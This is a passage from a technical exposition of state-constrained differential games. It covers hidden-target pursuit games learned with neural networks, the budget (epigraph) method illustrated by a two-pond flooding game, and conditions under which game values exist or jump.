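Here g₁ and g₂ are the payoffs for the upper and lower targets. Vex takes a function of p and returns the largest convex function that never exceeds it. With two targets, the graph of this new function has the shape of a string pulled tight under the original graph from p = 0 to p = 1.

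At a given state, the program first solves the min-max for each p on a list of beliefs, as though the next move would reveal nothing. It then computes the lower convex envelope of these values as a function of p. Where the envelope touches the graph, the attacker plays a move that conceals his target. Where the envelope lies below the graph, he splits the belief between the two ends of the straight segment and chooses between the corresponding moves with the probabilities given earlier. The min-max includes an extra term τ l(u, v) for effort. Since feasibility doesn't depend on p, the values at a given state are either all finite or all infinite.

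The program repeats all this at every step because the best time to reveal the target can depend on the state. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, point out that the informed player needs to shift the belief only in the first round of a repeated game, but may need to shift it at several moments in a differential game.

### The defender's separate problem

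The recursion gives the attacker's strategy but not the defender's. Within each step it lets the defender respond to the attacker's move, but a real defender has to act without seeing that move. The defender also doesn't know which target is real, so it can't choose the best reply for each one.

The defender instead solves a second game, called the dual. In place of a belief, the defender keeps two numbers, p̂₁ and p̂₂, the payoffs to aim for against an attacker with the upper target and one with the lower target. The attacker's payoff may fall short of these numbers, and the defender tries to minimize the larger of the two shortfalls. The shortfalls aren't weighted by probability, so the defender doesn't need to judge which target is more likely.

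The starting numbers come from the first game. They are the heights of the tangent to V at the initial belief, with p̂₁ measured at p = 1 and p̂₂ at p = 0. In the beer-quiche game, V is 1 − 5p/2 around p = 1/3, where p is the probability of the tough type, so the numbers are −3/2 and 1. By bullying everyone who orders quiche and half of those who order beer, player 2 holds the tough type to at most −3/2 and the weak type to at most 1, whatever they order. Weighted by 1/3 and 2/3, these give 1/6, the same value as before.

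Over time the defender works backwards with a similar recursion:

V*(T, x, p̂) = the larger of p̂₁ − ρ(x)g₁(x) and p̂₂ − ρ(x)g₂(x),

V*(t, x, p̂) = Vex( min over v of max over u of V*(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v), p̂ − τ l(u, v)) ).

This holds at feasible states, and V* is −∞ elsewhere. The convex hull is now taken over the two numbers in p̂ instead of a single belief, so the defender may need to mix three moves where the attacker needs two, and the function to be learned has ten inputs instead of nine.

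### Learning the set first and the values second

Ghimire and colleagues computed strategies for the full game over ten time steps, with the same acceleration limits and catching distance as before. They used neural networks because a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁶ values for the eight state variables alone.

They learned the infeasible set with a physics-informed neural network. Such a network takes a time and a state and returns an estimate B of the value. Software can differentiate that estimate with respect to the inputs, so the program can put it into the differential equation and measure how far the equation is from holding. Here the error to be reduced was

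|min{ b(x) − B, ∂B/∂t + H }| + C₁ |B(T, x) − b(x)|,

summed over sampled times and states. As in the collision game, b is the distance between the players minus the catching radius, and C₁ sets how much the final condition counts. Training needs no solved examples, because the equation supplies the target.

The network first trained for 10,000 iterations on the final condition alone. It then trained for 100,000 more on a time window that started at the end of the game and widened backwards, so it learned the late values before the earlier ones that depend on them. Of the 60,000 sampled states, 10,000 came from the set the paper's appendix labels C. Under the reversed sign used there, these are states in which the defender has already made the catch. Sampling them deliberately makes sense because two players placed at random on this pitch are within 0.05 of each other only about 0.2 per cent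 of the time.

A second set of networks learned the payoffs, using only states that the first network had classed as feasible. Working backwards from 0.9 seconds, the program sampled feasible states at each time step, solved the min-max at each belief, took the convex hull and fitted a new network to the results. The architecture forced the output to be convex in p. The program assigned infinity to states outside the learned feasible set and fitted no network there, so no network had to reproduce a jump from finite to infinite values.

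| | Infeasible set | Attacker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 1 | 10, one per time step |
| Inputs | time and 8 state variables | 8 state variables and p |
| Hidden layers | 3, with 512 neurons each | 5, with 256 neurons each |
| Training data | 60,000 states | 5,000 feasible states per step, each at about 100 beliefs |

Memory limited the number of feasible states, even on a machine with 56 processor cores and about 515 gigabytes of RAM. Five thousand points is very few in eight dimensions. A regular grid of that size would have fewer than three points along each axis, so the value networks have to interpolate over long distances. For the defender's problem, the team collected 250,000 samples, with p̂₁ and p̂₂ each between −14 and 14.

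### What the attacker did differently

In the example that Ghimire and colleagues plot, Hexner's strategy would get the attacker caught. With the constraint, the attacker avoids the defender while heading for his target, and he randomises some of his moves. They attribute the randomising to the constraint and the hidden target together, because both can make the graph over p bulge upwards. In these plots the defender responds to moves that a real defender would not yet have seen. When the defender plays the dual strategy instead, the play is more cautious.

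To measure how long the attacker conceals his target, they recorded the first time step at which p reached 0 or 1 and averaged it over ten simulations from each starting position. The defender always started at (−0.5, 0), the attacker's position varied, and both players began at rest. They also computed what the attacker gains by splitting the belief at a given step, compared with the best move that reveals nothing. The attacker tended to conceal his target when he started about equally far from both targets.

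In Hexner's game the revelation time is the same from every starting position, so a revelation time that varies across the pitch suggests that the constraint affects it. Limits on acceleration or errors in the networks could also cause some variation. The measure is also coarse, because the target still counts as hidden at a belief of 0.99 and the time can only change in steps of a tenth of a second.

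The experiment's largest gap is that nobody measured how errors in the learned infeasible set affect play. If the network wrongly marks a state as feasible, the attacker may steer into a position from which the defender can force a catch, even though the value network outputs a finite payoff. If it wrongly marks a state as infeasible, the attacker gives up space he could have used, or resigns a game he could have continued. The paper doesn't report how many states the network misclassified or how often the defender caught an attacker who started from a state marked feasible.

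The paper shows the learned set for two players at rest, with the defender at (−0.05, 0), and this slice would have been easy to check. The exact set is a disc of radius 0.05 around the defender, because an attacker outside it can copy the defender's every acceleration and keep his distance. The exact B here is the distance between the players minus 0.05. A network output 0.05 too high would shrink the disc to a point, and one 0.05 too low would double its radius. The head-on run, with its threshold of 0.234, would test states where speed matters.

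Ghimire and colleagues list four sources of error: the value networks, the learned infeasible set, the convex hull and the finite time step. They bound only the error from the hull, which is at most twice the spacing of the beliefs times the steepest slope of the value in p. With beliefs 0.01 apart, that is 0.02 times the slope. They checked the defender's learned strategy against an exact solution only in the game without the constraint, where they report larger errors for the defender than for the attacker.

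### From two players to twenty-two

The same group later modeled an American football play with eleven players on each side. In *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the attacking team two possible plays, a run by the running back and a throw by the quarterback. The defending team doesn't know which is coming. The state has 88 variables.

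The computation is manageable because splitting requires few moves. With two types and ten steps, the attacking team's strategy branches into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, however many accelerations are available. The defending team's dual problem has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. A method that tried ten values for every component of acceleration would have a tree of about 10⁴⁴⁰ paths. The program solved the game in 30 minutes on a laptop, and the attackers hid their play for half a second. Ghimire and colleagues call this comparable to the one second or so that coaches estimate, but the similarity is weak evidence because the model uses a scaled-down field and simplified players.

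They also tested learned values on a ten-step version of Hexner's game, where the exact revelation time is 0.5 seconds. Over 50 simulated games, the attacker revealed his target after an average of 0.60 ± 0.06 seconds. By the continuous-time figures above, revealing at 0.6 instead of 0.5 seconds loses just over a quarter of the benefit of hiding. Another of their programs optimised over the whole tree from one starting state and recovered the exact solution in five minutes. Ghimire, Xu and Ren later cut this to under a minute for the attacker's strategy, but their method requires linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs, and they left the defender's problem to future work.

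The 22-player game has no hard state constraint. The problem statement includes only running and terminal costs, and the theorems assume that both are bounded, which rules out an infinite payoff. One appendix lists acceleration limits for a "constrained case", the same limits as in 2024, but the paper defines no constraint function for that case and reports no results for it.

As a defender approaches the ball carrier in this game, a contact weight rises smoothly from near 0 towards 1, the two players' velocities blend and the carrier loses some control over his acceleration. The program combines these weights into a tackle probability and adds a multiple of it to the attacking team's running cost. The attackers can therefore accept some risk of a tackle if the play gains enough ground. The infinite payoff ruled this out for the lone attacker. The program also caps positions and speeds at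 their limits, so a player who reaches the edge of the field stops there without breaking a rule.

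## Two connected ponds: replacing infinite values with an extra variable

The football program avoids computing with infinite values by first learning the feasible set and then fitting values only inside it. Lee and Tomlin instead compute a function that is finite at every state, including infeasible ones, and then obtain the constrained value V from it. Their example is a game about flooding.

A gate connects two ponds with water levels x₁ and x₂, in metres. Player 1 sets the gate's opening u between 0 and 1. Player 2 is the rain, which raises pond 1 at a rate v between 0 and 10 metres per second. The deeper pond 1 is, the faster water flows through the gate:

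x₁' = v − u √(19.62 x₁)

x₂' = 0.5 u √(19.62 x₁) − 0.5 x₂

The number 19.62 is twice the acceleration of gravity. Pond 2 has twice the base area of pond 1, so each metre that leaves pond 1 raises pond 2 by half a metre. The last term is drinking water drawn from pond 2. Pond 1 must stay between 0 and 15 m and pond 2 between 1 and 5 m, so

c(x) = max{ |x₁ − 7.5| − 7.5, |x₂ − 3| − 2 }.

The game lasts one second, and the payoff is the highest level that pond 1 reaches. No real pond fills this fast, but Lee and Tomlin point out that the numbers and units are easy to change.

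Suppose the ponds start at 10 m and 4 m. If pond 2 had no limit, Player 1 could open the gate fully. Water would leave pond 1 at 14 m/s, faster than any rain could replace it, so the level would never rise above 10 m and U = 10. But pond 2 can rise only one more metre, which takes two metres of water from pond 1. Withdrawals for drinking water lower pond 2 by at most another 2.5 m in one second, which makes room for five more metres from pond 1. Player 1 can release at most 7 m from pond 1 while the rain adds 10 m, so pond 1 ends at 13 m or higher. The exact value V is about 13.1. Player 1 achieves it by filling pond 2 to its limit in the first 0.2 seconds and holding it there, because drinking water is withdrawn faster when the pond is fuller.

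If pond 1 starts at 13 m instead, the same calculation gives at least 16 m. The rain can then force one of the ponds over its limit, so V is infinite.

### A budget for Player 1

The method is easiest to follow in a game with a fixed final time and payoff g(x(T)). Give Player 1 a budget z and score each path by

J = max{ largest c(x(s)) between t and T, g(x(T)) − z }.

J is zero or less exactly when the path stays in C and the payoff is within the budget. Let W(t, x, z) be the value of the game with payoff J. This game has no constraint, because a path that leaves C simply gets a worse score. Then

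V(t, x) = the smallest z for which W(t, x, z) ≤ 0.

To prove this, suppose that Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees J ≤ 0. That strategy keeps every path in C and the payoff at or below z, so V ≤ z. Conversely, a strategy that keeps every path in C and the payoff at or below z guarantees J ≤ 0, so W ≤ 0. If no z gives W ≤ 0, Player 1 can't guarantee any finite payoff while staying in C, and V is infinite.

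Both outcomes occur in the braking game, where c = −s and the payoff is 1 + |s(T)|. A vehicle 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with 8 seconds left, overshoots the wall by at least 10 m against the worst disturbance, so W is at least 10 for every budget. A vehicle 60 m away at the same speed, with 4 seconds left, can finish at the wall.

| Budget z | W from 30 m, 8 s left | W from 60 m, 4 s left |
|---|---|---|
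| −20 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | −2 |
| 100 | 10 | −20 |

In the last column, W first reaches zero at z = 1, so V = 1. With a budget of 5, Player 1 does best to finish 2 m short of the wall, where the payoff is 3 and 2 units of budget remain. With a budget of 100, the payoff no longer matters, so Player 1 brakes fully and keeps 20 m from the wall.

The idea comes from *A general Hamilton-Jacobi framework for nonlinear state-constrained control problems* (Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani, 2013). Viability theory had already described V through its epigraph, the set of points (x, z) with z ≥ V(t, x), which lie on or above the graph of V. Altarovici and colleagues showed that a continuous function can mark out this set, so standard programs for Hamilton-Jacobi equations can be used.

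### When Player 1 can achieve the smallest budget

W is continuous and never increases with z, so if any budget gives W ≤ 0, there is a smallest such budget. This does not establish that the smallest budget equals V, because the proof assumed that Player 1 has a strategy guaranteeing J ≤ 0 whenever W ≤ 0. If W is exactly zero, Player 1 may only be able to make J arbitrarily small but still positive, and any positive J can mean a violation.

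Altarovici and colleagues give an example with one player. A point moves right at speed 1 and must also move up or down at speed exactly 1. It starts on the centre line of the corridor |x₂| ≤ (x₁ − ½)², which narrows to a single point halfway along. The point can follow the centre line only by zigzagging, and near the narrowest place every zigzag crosses the edge. Smaller zigzags reduce the violation but never remove it. W is therefore zero for a large enough budget, even though no path stays in the corridor and V is infinite.

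If the point could choose any vertical speed between −1 and 1, it could go straight through. The general condition is convexity, which means that any mixture of two velocities available to Player 1 must also be available. With running costs, the condition applies to the velocity and the rate of cost together. In a game, it must hold for each fixed move of Player 2.

Convexity is enough if Player 1 reacts, but it may not be if Player 2 does. Suppose a boat's engine and the current both have top speed 1, and the boat must stay exactly at the buoy, so c = |x|. If Player 1 reacts, the engine cancels the current and the boat never moves. If Player 2 reacts, the current can always push the same way as the engine, or to the right when the engine is off, so the boat has to move. Player 1 can still keep it as close to the buoy as desired by switching direction quickly. W is therefore zero in both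 cases for a large enough budget, but V is infinite when Player 2 reacts. Lee and Tomlin state the formula for V under both orders of play. Their proof for the case where Player 2 reacts assumes that Player 1 always has a control that achieves the value, which is false here.

These exceptions occur only when W is exactly zero. If W is negative for some z, Player 1 can stay in C and keep the payoff below z under either order, with or without convexity.

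### The equation for W

Over a short time h, a path can get its worst score either now or later:

W(t, x, z) ≈ min over u of max over v of max{ c(x), W(t + h, x + h f(x, u, v), z) }.

W is therefore never below c(x). Where it is above c(x), the present state doesn't set the score, and the one-step argument from the unconstrained game gives the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Together,

max{ c(x) − W, ∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) } = 0, with W(T, x, z) = max{ c(x), g(x) − z }.

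Here H is again the min over u of the max over v of p · f, and ∇W contains only the derivatives in x. When z is so large that the payoff never matters, this is the capped equation from the collision game with the signs reversed, and W is −B. The same computation therefore also gives the feasible set, which, apart from the borderline cases above, is the set of states where W ≤ 0 for a large enough budget.

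W is finite because every path has a finite score. It also can't jump. If two games start a small distance δ apart, the players use the same controls in both, and f changes at most L times as fast as x, then the two paths stay within e^(L(T − t)) δ of each other. If c and g also change at most in proportion to x, the scores differ by at most a fixed multiple of δ. Taking maxima and minima over the players' choices doesn't enlarge the difference, so W is Lipschitz, which means its slope is bounded.

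That bound can be very loose. For the braking vehicle with 8 seconds left, the bound on the slope is almost 3,000, but at 30 m and 20 m/s W changes by only about 4 for each extra metre per second. But V has no such bound. If the vehicle at 20 m/s starts 39.9 m from the wall instead of 40 m, V jumps from 1 to infinity, while W for a large budget rises only from 0 to 0.1.

Altarovici and colleagues prove that W is the only continuous viscosity solution of its equation. They don't need Soner's inward-pointing condition, which the braking vehicle fails. They also don't need a special test at the edge of C, because W continues smoothly enough across that edge.

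Because the state can cross the edge of C, the model must also make sense outside C, where a pond might hold a negative amount of water. Altarovici and colleagues suggest slowing the motion to a stop beyond some distance from C, which changes W but not the region where W ≤ 0. Lee and Tomlin faced a related problem inside C, where the slope of the square root becomes infinite as pond 1 empties. Below 1 m, they replace the square root with 4.82 sin(1.17x₁), which matches its value and slope at 1 m.

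We can also replace c with any Lipschitz function that has the same sign as c at every point without changing the region or V. For example, we could measure the violation in centimetres instead of metres. But multiplying c by 100 changes the slopes of W, and therefore the errors on a grid.

### Running costs

If the payoff also includes a cost that accumulates at rate ℓ(x, u, v), Player 1 pays it out of the budget:

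z' = −ℓ(x, u, v).

At the end, g(x(T)) − z(T) equals the total cost minus the original budget, so the proof works as before. In the equation, the players now take the min and max of

∇W · f(x, u, v) − ℓ(x, u, v) ∂W/∂z.

Altarovici and colleagues use this method to find how little fuel a boat needs to reach an island at time 10 while avoiding two rectangular obstacles. The boat's top speed is 1, and the current flows at 2 − 0.5y², where y is the distance from the centre of the channel. Near the centre, the current reaches twice the boat's top speed, so a boat just upstream of an obstacle may be unable to avoid it. Fuel use is proportional to speed through the water, and the best choice in the equation is either to run the engine at full power or to drift. The boat should run its engine when moving one unit of distance lowers W by more than losing one unit of budget raises it.

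We add one more entry to the final condition for the island, a function that is positive outside the island. The boat burns 10 units of fuel if it runs at full power for the whole trip, so a larger budget never helps. If W is positive at z = 10, the boat can't reach the island safely on time.

For games without an end, costs usually count less the later they occur. If the discount rate is λ, the unspent budget has to grow at the same rate:

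z' = λz − ℓ(x, u, v).

Altarovici and colleagues also discount the violation. This doesn't change its sign, so even a violation far in the future makes the score positive. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the same rule for z to give neural networks a continuous value to learn.

### Paying for the worst or best moment

The payoff in the pond game depends on the whole path, since it is the highest level pond 1 reaches. Lee and Tomlin handle this by requiring Player 1 to stay within the budget at every moment:

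max{ c(x) − W, g(x) − z − W, ∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) } = 0.

With g = x₁, the budget z acts as a second, adjustable limit on pond 1. V is the lowest such limit that Player 1 can guarantee to meet while also meeting the original limits. A budget above 15 m has no effect, because the constraint already limits pond 1 to 15 m.

In their other variant, Player 1 pays for the best moment and has to respect the constraint only until then. Their example is a car that has to get close to its goal lane at some moment and must not hit other cars on the way. The equation becomes

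max{ c(x) − W, min{ g(x) − z − W, ∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) } } = 0.

Both variants have the same final condition as before. In *Safety-Guaranteed Autonomy under Uncertainty* (Lee, 2022), a lane change past an obstacle moving at 5 m/s takes 0.47 seconds without an opponent and 0.576 seconds with one. When the obstacle moves at 10 m/s, the times are 0.582 and 0.7 seconds.

When the dynamics, costs and constraint don't change over time, Lee and Tomlin can replace the entry g − z − W with the freezing control from the collision game. Player 2 freezes the system at the worst moment in the first variant, and Player 1 freezes it at the best moment in the second. Freezing also stops the running cost.

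Without a running cost, z stays constant during a game, so each budget gives a separate problem, one of the yes-or-no tasks that Hirsch and colleagues list. Adding a running cost makes z change during the game, which links these problems.

### What the computation gave for the ponds

The gate and the rain enter the equations separately, so Isaacs's condition holds and it doesn't matter which player reacts to the other. Lee and Tomlin used 81 grid points for each pond, 81 for z and 201 for time. The computation took 237 seconds on a laptop.

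They report the value V for three starting states. In all three, Player 1 can leave the gate fully open without pushing pond 2 past its limits. The rain does the most harm at full strength, so V is the level of pond 1 after one second of full rain with the gate fully open. The results are therefore easy to check by hand.

| Starting levels (pond 1, pond 2) | Lee and Tomlin's value | From their equations by hand |
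|---|---|---|
| 1.60 m, 2.85 m | 4 | 3.95 |
| 2.6 m, 2 m | 6 | 4.24 |
| 0.05 m, 2 m | 4.22 or 4.5 | 3.60 |

The paper gives two different values for the third state, one in a caption and one in the text. The result for the first state agrees well, but the result for the second is 1.76 m too high, which is hard to explain by grid points about 0.2 m apart. When the paper reprints the equations with the sine curve, it leaves out the drinking water term, which Lee restores in the thesis. That omission doesn't explain the error either, because without the term the three values would be about 7.3, 6.6 and 4.05, and the first would no longer agree. The errors are at least conservative, since Player 1 can do better than the reported values.

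Lee and Tomlin also simulated two games. To find each player's control, they started with z = V, tracked the state and the budget together, and used the gradient of W at each moment. When the ponds start at 10 m and 4 m, it rains the whole time, and pond 2 ends exactly at its limit of 5 m. The levels don't follow smooth curves, because the controls keep switching between their extremes.

The second game starts with the ponds at 2 m and 1.1 m. Player 2, who controls the rain, withholds it to try to leave pond 2 with too little water. Player 1 keeps both ponds above their minimum levels, and pond 1 peaks after 0.015 seconds. This can't be player 2's best play, because steady full rain would raise pond 1 to 4.06 m even with the gate fully open.

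An error in z could explain this. Pond 2 starts only 0.1 m above its lower limit, so W is at least −0.1. If the computed budget is more than 0.1 m too high, full rain leaves the payoff more than 0.1 m below the budget. Raising pond 1 then no longer affects the score, and the rain can improve it only by pushing a pond towards a limit. The table shows errors large enough for this. A program that follows W can therefore choose the wrong control for Player 2 while the constraint and the budget still hold.

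Errors in W can also hide a violation. Lee and Tomlin recommend adding a margin by requiring c(x) + ε ≤ 0 for some small positive ε, but they don't say how large ε should be.

### Extending the method to games

The 2013 paper is mostly about problems with one player but already has a section on games. Its definition has Player 1 react, but its Hamiltonian puts the min over u outside the max over v, which is correct for the game in which Player 2 reacts. The two orders of min and max give the same Hamiltonian under Isaacs's condition, but not in Berkovitz's game, where the printed equation would give the value for the wrong order of play. Lee and Tomlin give each order of play its own Hamiltonian.

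*A Differential game control problem with state constraints* (Gammoudi and Zidani, 2022) extends the method to games in which the players' controls are coupled in the dynamics, the constraint and the costs. The paper also links the best strategies of the game for W to those of the constrained game and constructs approximately optimal feedback rules for both players. Its example is an aircraft landing in wind, with the wind as the opponent. The feedback rules matter in practice because a pilot can't work out what to do from V alone.

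An earlier paper, *Value function and optimal trajectories for a maximum running cost control problem* (2018), studied one-player problems whose payoff is determined by the worst moment along the path. It compared several ways of reconstructing the best path, gave convergence results, and tested the methods on an aircraft that has to abort a landing. The aircraft model has five state variables, which is about the most a grid can handle.

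### What the extra variable costs

On Lee and Tomlin's grid, adding z increases the number of points from 6,561 to 531,441. The indicator method needs one grid for the feasible set and another for V, a total of 13,122 points, or about one-fortieth as many. It also allows running costs without an extra dimension, because the recursion can add them at each step.

Finding V from W takes little computation by comparison. W never increases with z, so a program can search 81 budgets by repeated halving, with at most seven tests. Without a running cost, each budget in the pond game is a separate two-dimensional problem, so a user who needs V at only one starting state can solve at most seven of these problems instead of all 81. Even for the full table, the program needs to hold only one budget's grid in memory at a time.

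With a running cost, the problems for different budgets have to be solved together. Altarovici and colleagues say that only the surface W = 0 is needed, so a program that updates only the points near it can reduce the computation almost to that of a problem in the original dimension. As in the collision game, rebuilding the function uses up part of the saving.

Errors also grow when we turn W back into V. For the vehicle at 60 m, W falls by half a unit for each extra unit of budget above 1, so an error of 0.1 in W can become an error of 0.2 in V. Near the edge of the feasible set, W can stay just below zero over a wide range of budgets, so a small error there can change V from finite to infinite or back. An error in the indicator method's feasible set has the same effect.

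When the payoff is known and the system has few variables, the extra dimension is very useful. One equation gives both the feasible set and the value, its solution has no jumps, and the sign of the payoff doesn't matter because the budget is subtracted. The 2024 indicator method of Ghimire and colleagues has a sound recursion but no correct equation for V, and its multiplication works only if the payoff is positive.

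The indicator handles random strategies better than the budget method does. Suppose Player 1 tosses a coin between a path with J = −2 and one with J = 1. The average is −0.5, but half of the games break the constraint or the budget. Requiring J ≤ 0 in every game would rule out these violations, but it would also force every payoff under the budget. The football attacker with a hidden target needs only a low average payoff. Multiplying the indicator by infinity excludes any chance of a catch and still allows payoffs to average out. A budget method for that game would have to separate the constraint from the payoff again.

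Both methods still use a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Lee and Tomlin consider their method intractable for systems with more than four or five dimensions. One alternative in Lee's thesis is to use Hopf-Lax formulas, which replace the differential equation with an optimisation problem that needs no grid. Lee solves a formation problem with 12 state variables this way. However, the formulas require the Hamiltonian to be convex in the gradient, which is generally not the case when there is an opponent.

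## Players confined to regions: when the value exists and when it jumps

So far only Player 1 has had to stay inside a region, but in a pursuit inside walls both players must. In a famous example, a lion chases an equally fast man around a circular arena. Feng, Villanueva and Houska (2019), in *Backward-Forward Reachable Set Splitting for State-Constrained Differential Games*, recall Besicovitch's 1952 proof that the man can escape forever. The man makes a series of straight dashes, each at right angles to the line through himself and the lion, towards the side where the centre of the arena lies. The lion can't catch him during a dash, because every point of it is nearer to the man's starting point than to the lion's. Each dash adds at most the square of its length to the square of his distance from the centre. If the lengths shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares have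 a finite sum, so a man whose first dash is short enough never reaches the wall. The lengths themselves have an infinite sum, so he can keep running this way forever.

Under state constraints, the lower and upper values can differ even when Isaacs's condition holds, and V can jump between neighbouring feasible states. Neither problem arises in the unconstrained theory. The jump can occur even in a game with one player.

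### Above or below the wedge

A point moves to the right at speed 1, and Player 1 controls only its vertical speed a, between −1 and 1:

x₁' = 1, x₂' = a.

The game lasts one second. The point must satisfy x₁ ≤ |x₂|, which keeps it out of a wedge that opens to the right from the origin. The payoff is 2 plus the final height x₂(T), with the height clipped to lie between −1 and 1, so Player 1 wants to finish low.

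Every allowed state is feasible. If Player 1 moves away from the centre line at full speed, |x₂| grows as fast as x₁ and the point never enters the wedge.

Suppose the point starts at (−0.1, 0.1). With a = −1 it reaches the tip after 0.1 seconds, follows the lower edge of the wedge and finishes at (0.9, −0.9). It can't descend more than 1 unit in a second, so it can't finish lower, and V = 1.1.

The point now starts slightly higher, at (−0.1, 0.1 + ε). To pass below the wedge, it has to reach the centre line before x₁ becomes positive. It has 0.1 seconds to do so and can descend only 0.1, which leaves it ε too high. It therefore has to pass above the wedge and finish at a height of at least 0.9. It can finish at exactly 0.9 by descending to ε, holding that height until it meets the upper edge, and then following the edge. So V = 2.9, however small ε is.

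| Starting height, with x₁ = −0.1 | Unconstrained value U | Constrained value V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.101 | 1.101 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

With h seconds left, the value jumps by 2(h − x₂) across the part of the line x₂ = −x₁ above the centre line. The jump is largest beside the tip and shrinks to zero at x₂ = h, where the point would reach the tip only as the game ends.

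On the line itself, V takes the lower of the two values. It is therefore lower semicontinuous there, meaning that its value never exceeds the limit of its values at nearby points. Altarovici and colleagues note that V has this property in one-player problems if the available velocities form a convex set, as they do here.

The point that had to go around a disc also had two routes, but its value had only a kink because both routes were equally long at the dividing line. At the wedge, the lower route is much better but is unavailable above the dividing line, so the value jumps there. A player on the dividing line also has no margin for error. If Player 1 reads a height of 0.1 when the true height is 0.101, the plan for passing below takes the point into the wedge.

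### What an inward push repairs

Soner's inward-pointing condition, under which Player 1 can always move inwards from the edge of C, rules out such jumps. If η > 0 is the minimum inward speed, then wherever c has a gradient the condition is

min over u of ∇c · f(x, u) ≤ −η.

To see why this makes V continuous, take a safe path from one state and start from another state a small distance δ away. If Player 1 copies the original control, the new path stays within a fixed multiple of δ of the old one, so it may leave C, but only by a multiple of δ. Player 1 can prevent this by steering inwards near the edge for a time proportional to δ/η and then resuming the original control with that delay. The repaired path is safe and ends within a multiple of δ of the original endpoint, so the payoffs differ by at most a multiple of δ. The same argument works with the two states exchanged, so V is Lipschitz.

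*State Constrained Two Player Differential Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Bettiol and Rouot, 2024) proves a general version of this repair. In a game, the repaired control must also be non-anticipative. The delay makes this possible, because Player 1 copies only moves that have already happened.

On the upper edge of the wedge, ∇c = (1, −1), so ∇c · f = 1 − a, which is never negative. The best control, a = 1, only follows the edge, so the condition fails at every edge point, but the jump in V comes from the failure at the tip. If the vertical speed could reach 2, player 1 could steer inwards from every edge point except the tip, and V would still jump. From (−0.1, 0.2) the point could just pass below and V would be 1, while from any slightly higher start V would be 2.9.

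The function c has no gradient at the tip. Bettiol and Rouot handle corners with the Clarke tangent cone, which contains the directions that stay in the set from the corner and from all nearby points of the set. Their condition requires an available velocity, or a mixture of available velocities, in the interior of this cone. At the tip of the wedge, a direction (d₁, d₂) must stay in the set from both edges, so it must satisfy d₁ ≤ −|d₂|. Every nonzero direction that does so points left, but the point always moves right, so the condition fails. Rounding off the tip wouldn't help, because the direction into the allowed set at the front of the obstacle would still be left. If the point could stop moving right, it would have time to descend before it reached the wedge, and V from a height of 0.101 would be 1.101.

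The Hamilton-Jacobi equation can still determine V when V jumps. Altarovici and colleagues describe an outward-pointing condition, which requires that each edge point be reachable by some path from the interior of C. Under that condition, V is the equation's only lower semicontinuous solution. The wedge meets the condition, since the point can reach any part of the edge by moving right from inside C. The auxiliary value W from the pond game needs neither condition.

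Like the braking vehicle, the football attacker fails Soner's condition because his controls change only his velocity, so he can't reverse at once.

### Two players who leave the constraint to each other

In a game where Player 1 reacts, the inward-pointing condition becomes

max over v of min over u of ∇c · f(x, u, v) ≤ −η.

Player 1 must be able to overcome anything Player 2 does at the edge. The boat at the weir meets this condition with an engine speed of 2 and a current of 1, since the left side is −1. If the current can reach 3, the left side is 1 and the condition fails.

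Bettiol, Quincampoix and Vinter (2019), in *Existence and Characterization of the Values of Two Player Differential Games*, prove that this condition makes the lower value locally Lipschitz if C has a smooth boundary. If C is also bounded and the players choose from closed, bounded sets of controls, the lower value is the only uniformly continuous constrained viscosity solution. The two controls may interact in the dynamics and the costs.

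Their upper value comes from a different set of rules. The player who reacts must keep the state in C, so in the upper game this duty passes to Player 2. They assume the mirror image of the condition above, under which Player 2 can overcome Player 1 at the edge. Even when both conditions and Isaacs's condition hold, the two values can differ, as they show with this game:

x' = u + v, with u = −3 or 1, v = −2 or 2, and x ≤ 0.

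The state starts at 0, the game lasts one second, and the payoff is the integral of v − u.

If Player 1 reacts and must keep the constraint, Player 2 can hold v = 2 throughout. Player 1 then needs an average u of at most −2 to stay at or below 0, so the payoff is at least 4. If Player 2 reacts and must keep the constraint, Player 1 can hold u = 1 throughout. Player 2 then needs an average v of at most −1, so the payoff is at most −2. The reacting player can get as close as desired to these bounds by switching quickly, so the lower value is 4 and the upper value is −2. The lower value normally can't exceed the upper value, but it does here because a different player must keep the constraint in each case.

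At the edge, the player with the duty can always push the state inwards at speed 1. But neither player wants to, because their better choices for the payoff are u = 1 and v = 2, which together push the state upwards at speed 3. If Player 1 has the duty in both games, as the football attacker does, both values are 4.

Bettiol and colleagues add a further condition to make their two values agree. For every gradient p, some pair of best controls in the Hamiltonian must together point inwards at the edge. In the example, p = 0 gives the outward speed of 3, so the condition fails. They acknowledge that the full set of conditions is highly restrictive, because each player must be able to overpower the other. They also argue that engineers who design against disturbances need only the lower value. That is reasonable under these rules, because a disturbance is not required to keep the machine safe.

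The values can still differ when Player 1 has the duty in both games. For the boat that had to stay exactly at the buoy, V was finite when Player 1 reacted and infinite when Player 2 did, although Isaacs's condition held. In that game C is a single point, so it has no interior for a control to steer the boat into.

### A region for each player

The question of duty disappears if each player moves separately inside a separate region. Player 1 controls a state y that must stay in A₁, and Player 2 controls a state z that must stay in A₂:

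y' = f₁(y, u), z' = f₂(z, v).

In the game of the lion and the man, for example, each player's permitted controls depend only on that player's own position, and neither can push the other through a wall. Isaacs's condition holds if the running cost also separates into one part for each player. The football constraint doesn't fit this pattern, because it limits the distance between the players, which both affect.

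Bettiol and Rouot review the earlier results. Bardi, Koike and Soravia proved that a pursuit game of this kind has a continuous value if both players have enough control over their own motion. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre then used viability theory to prove that the value exists without this controllability condition, but their theorem guarantees only that the value is lower semicontinuous.

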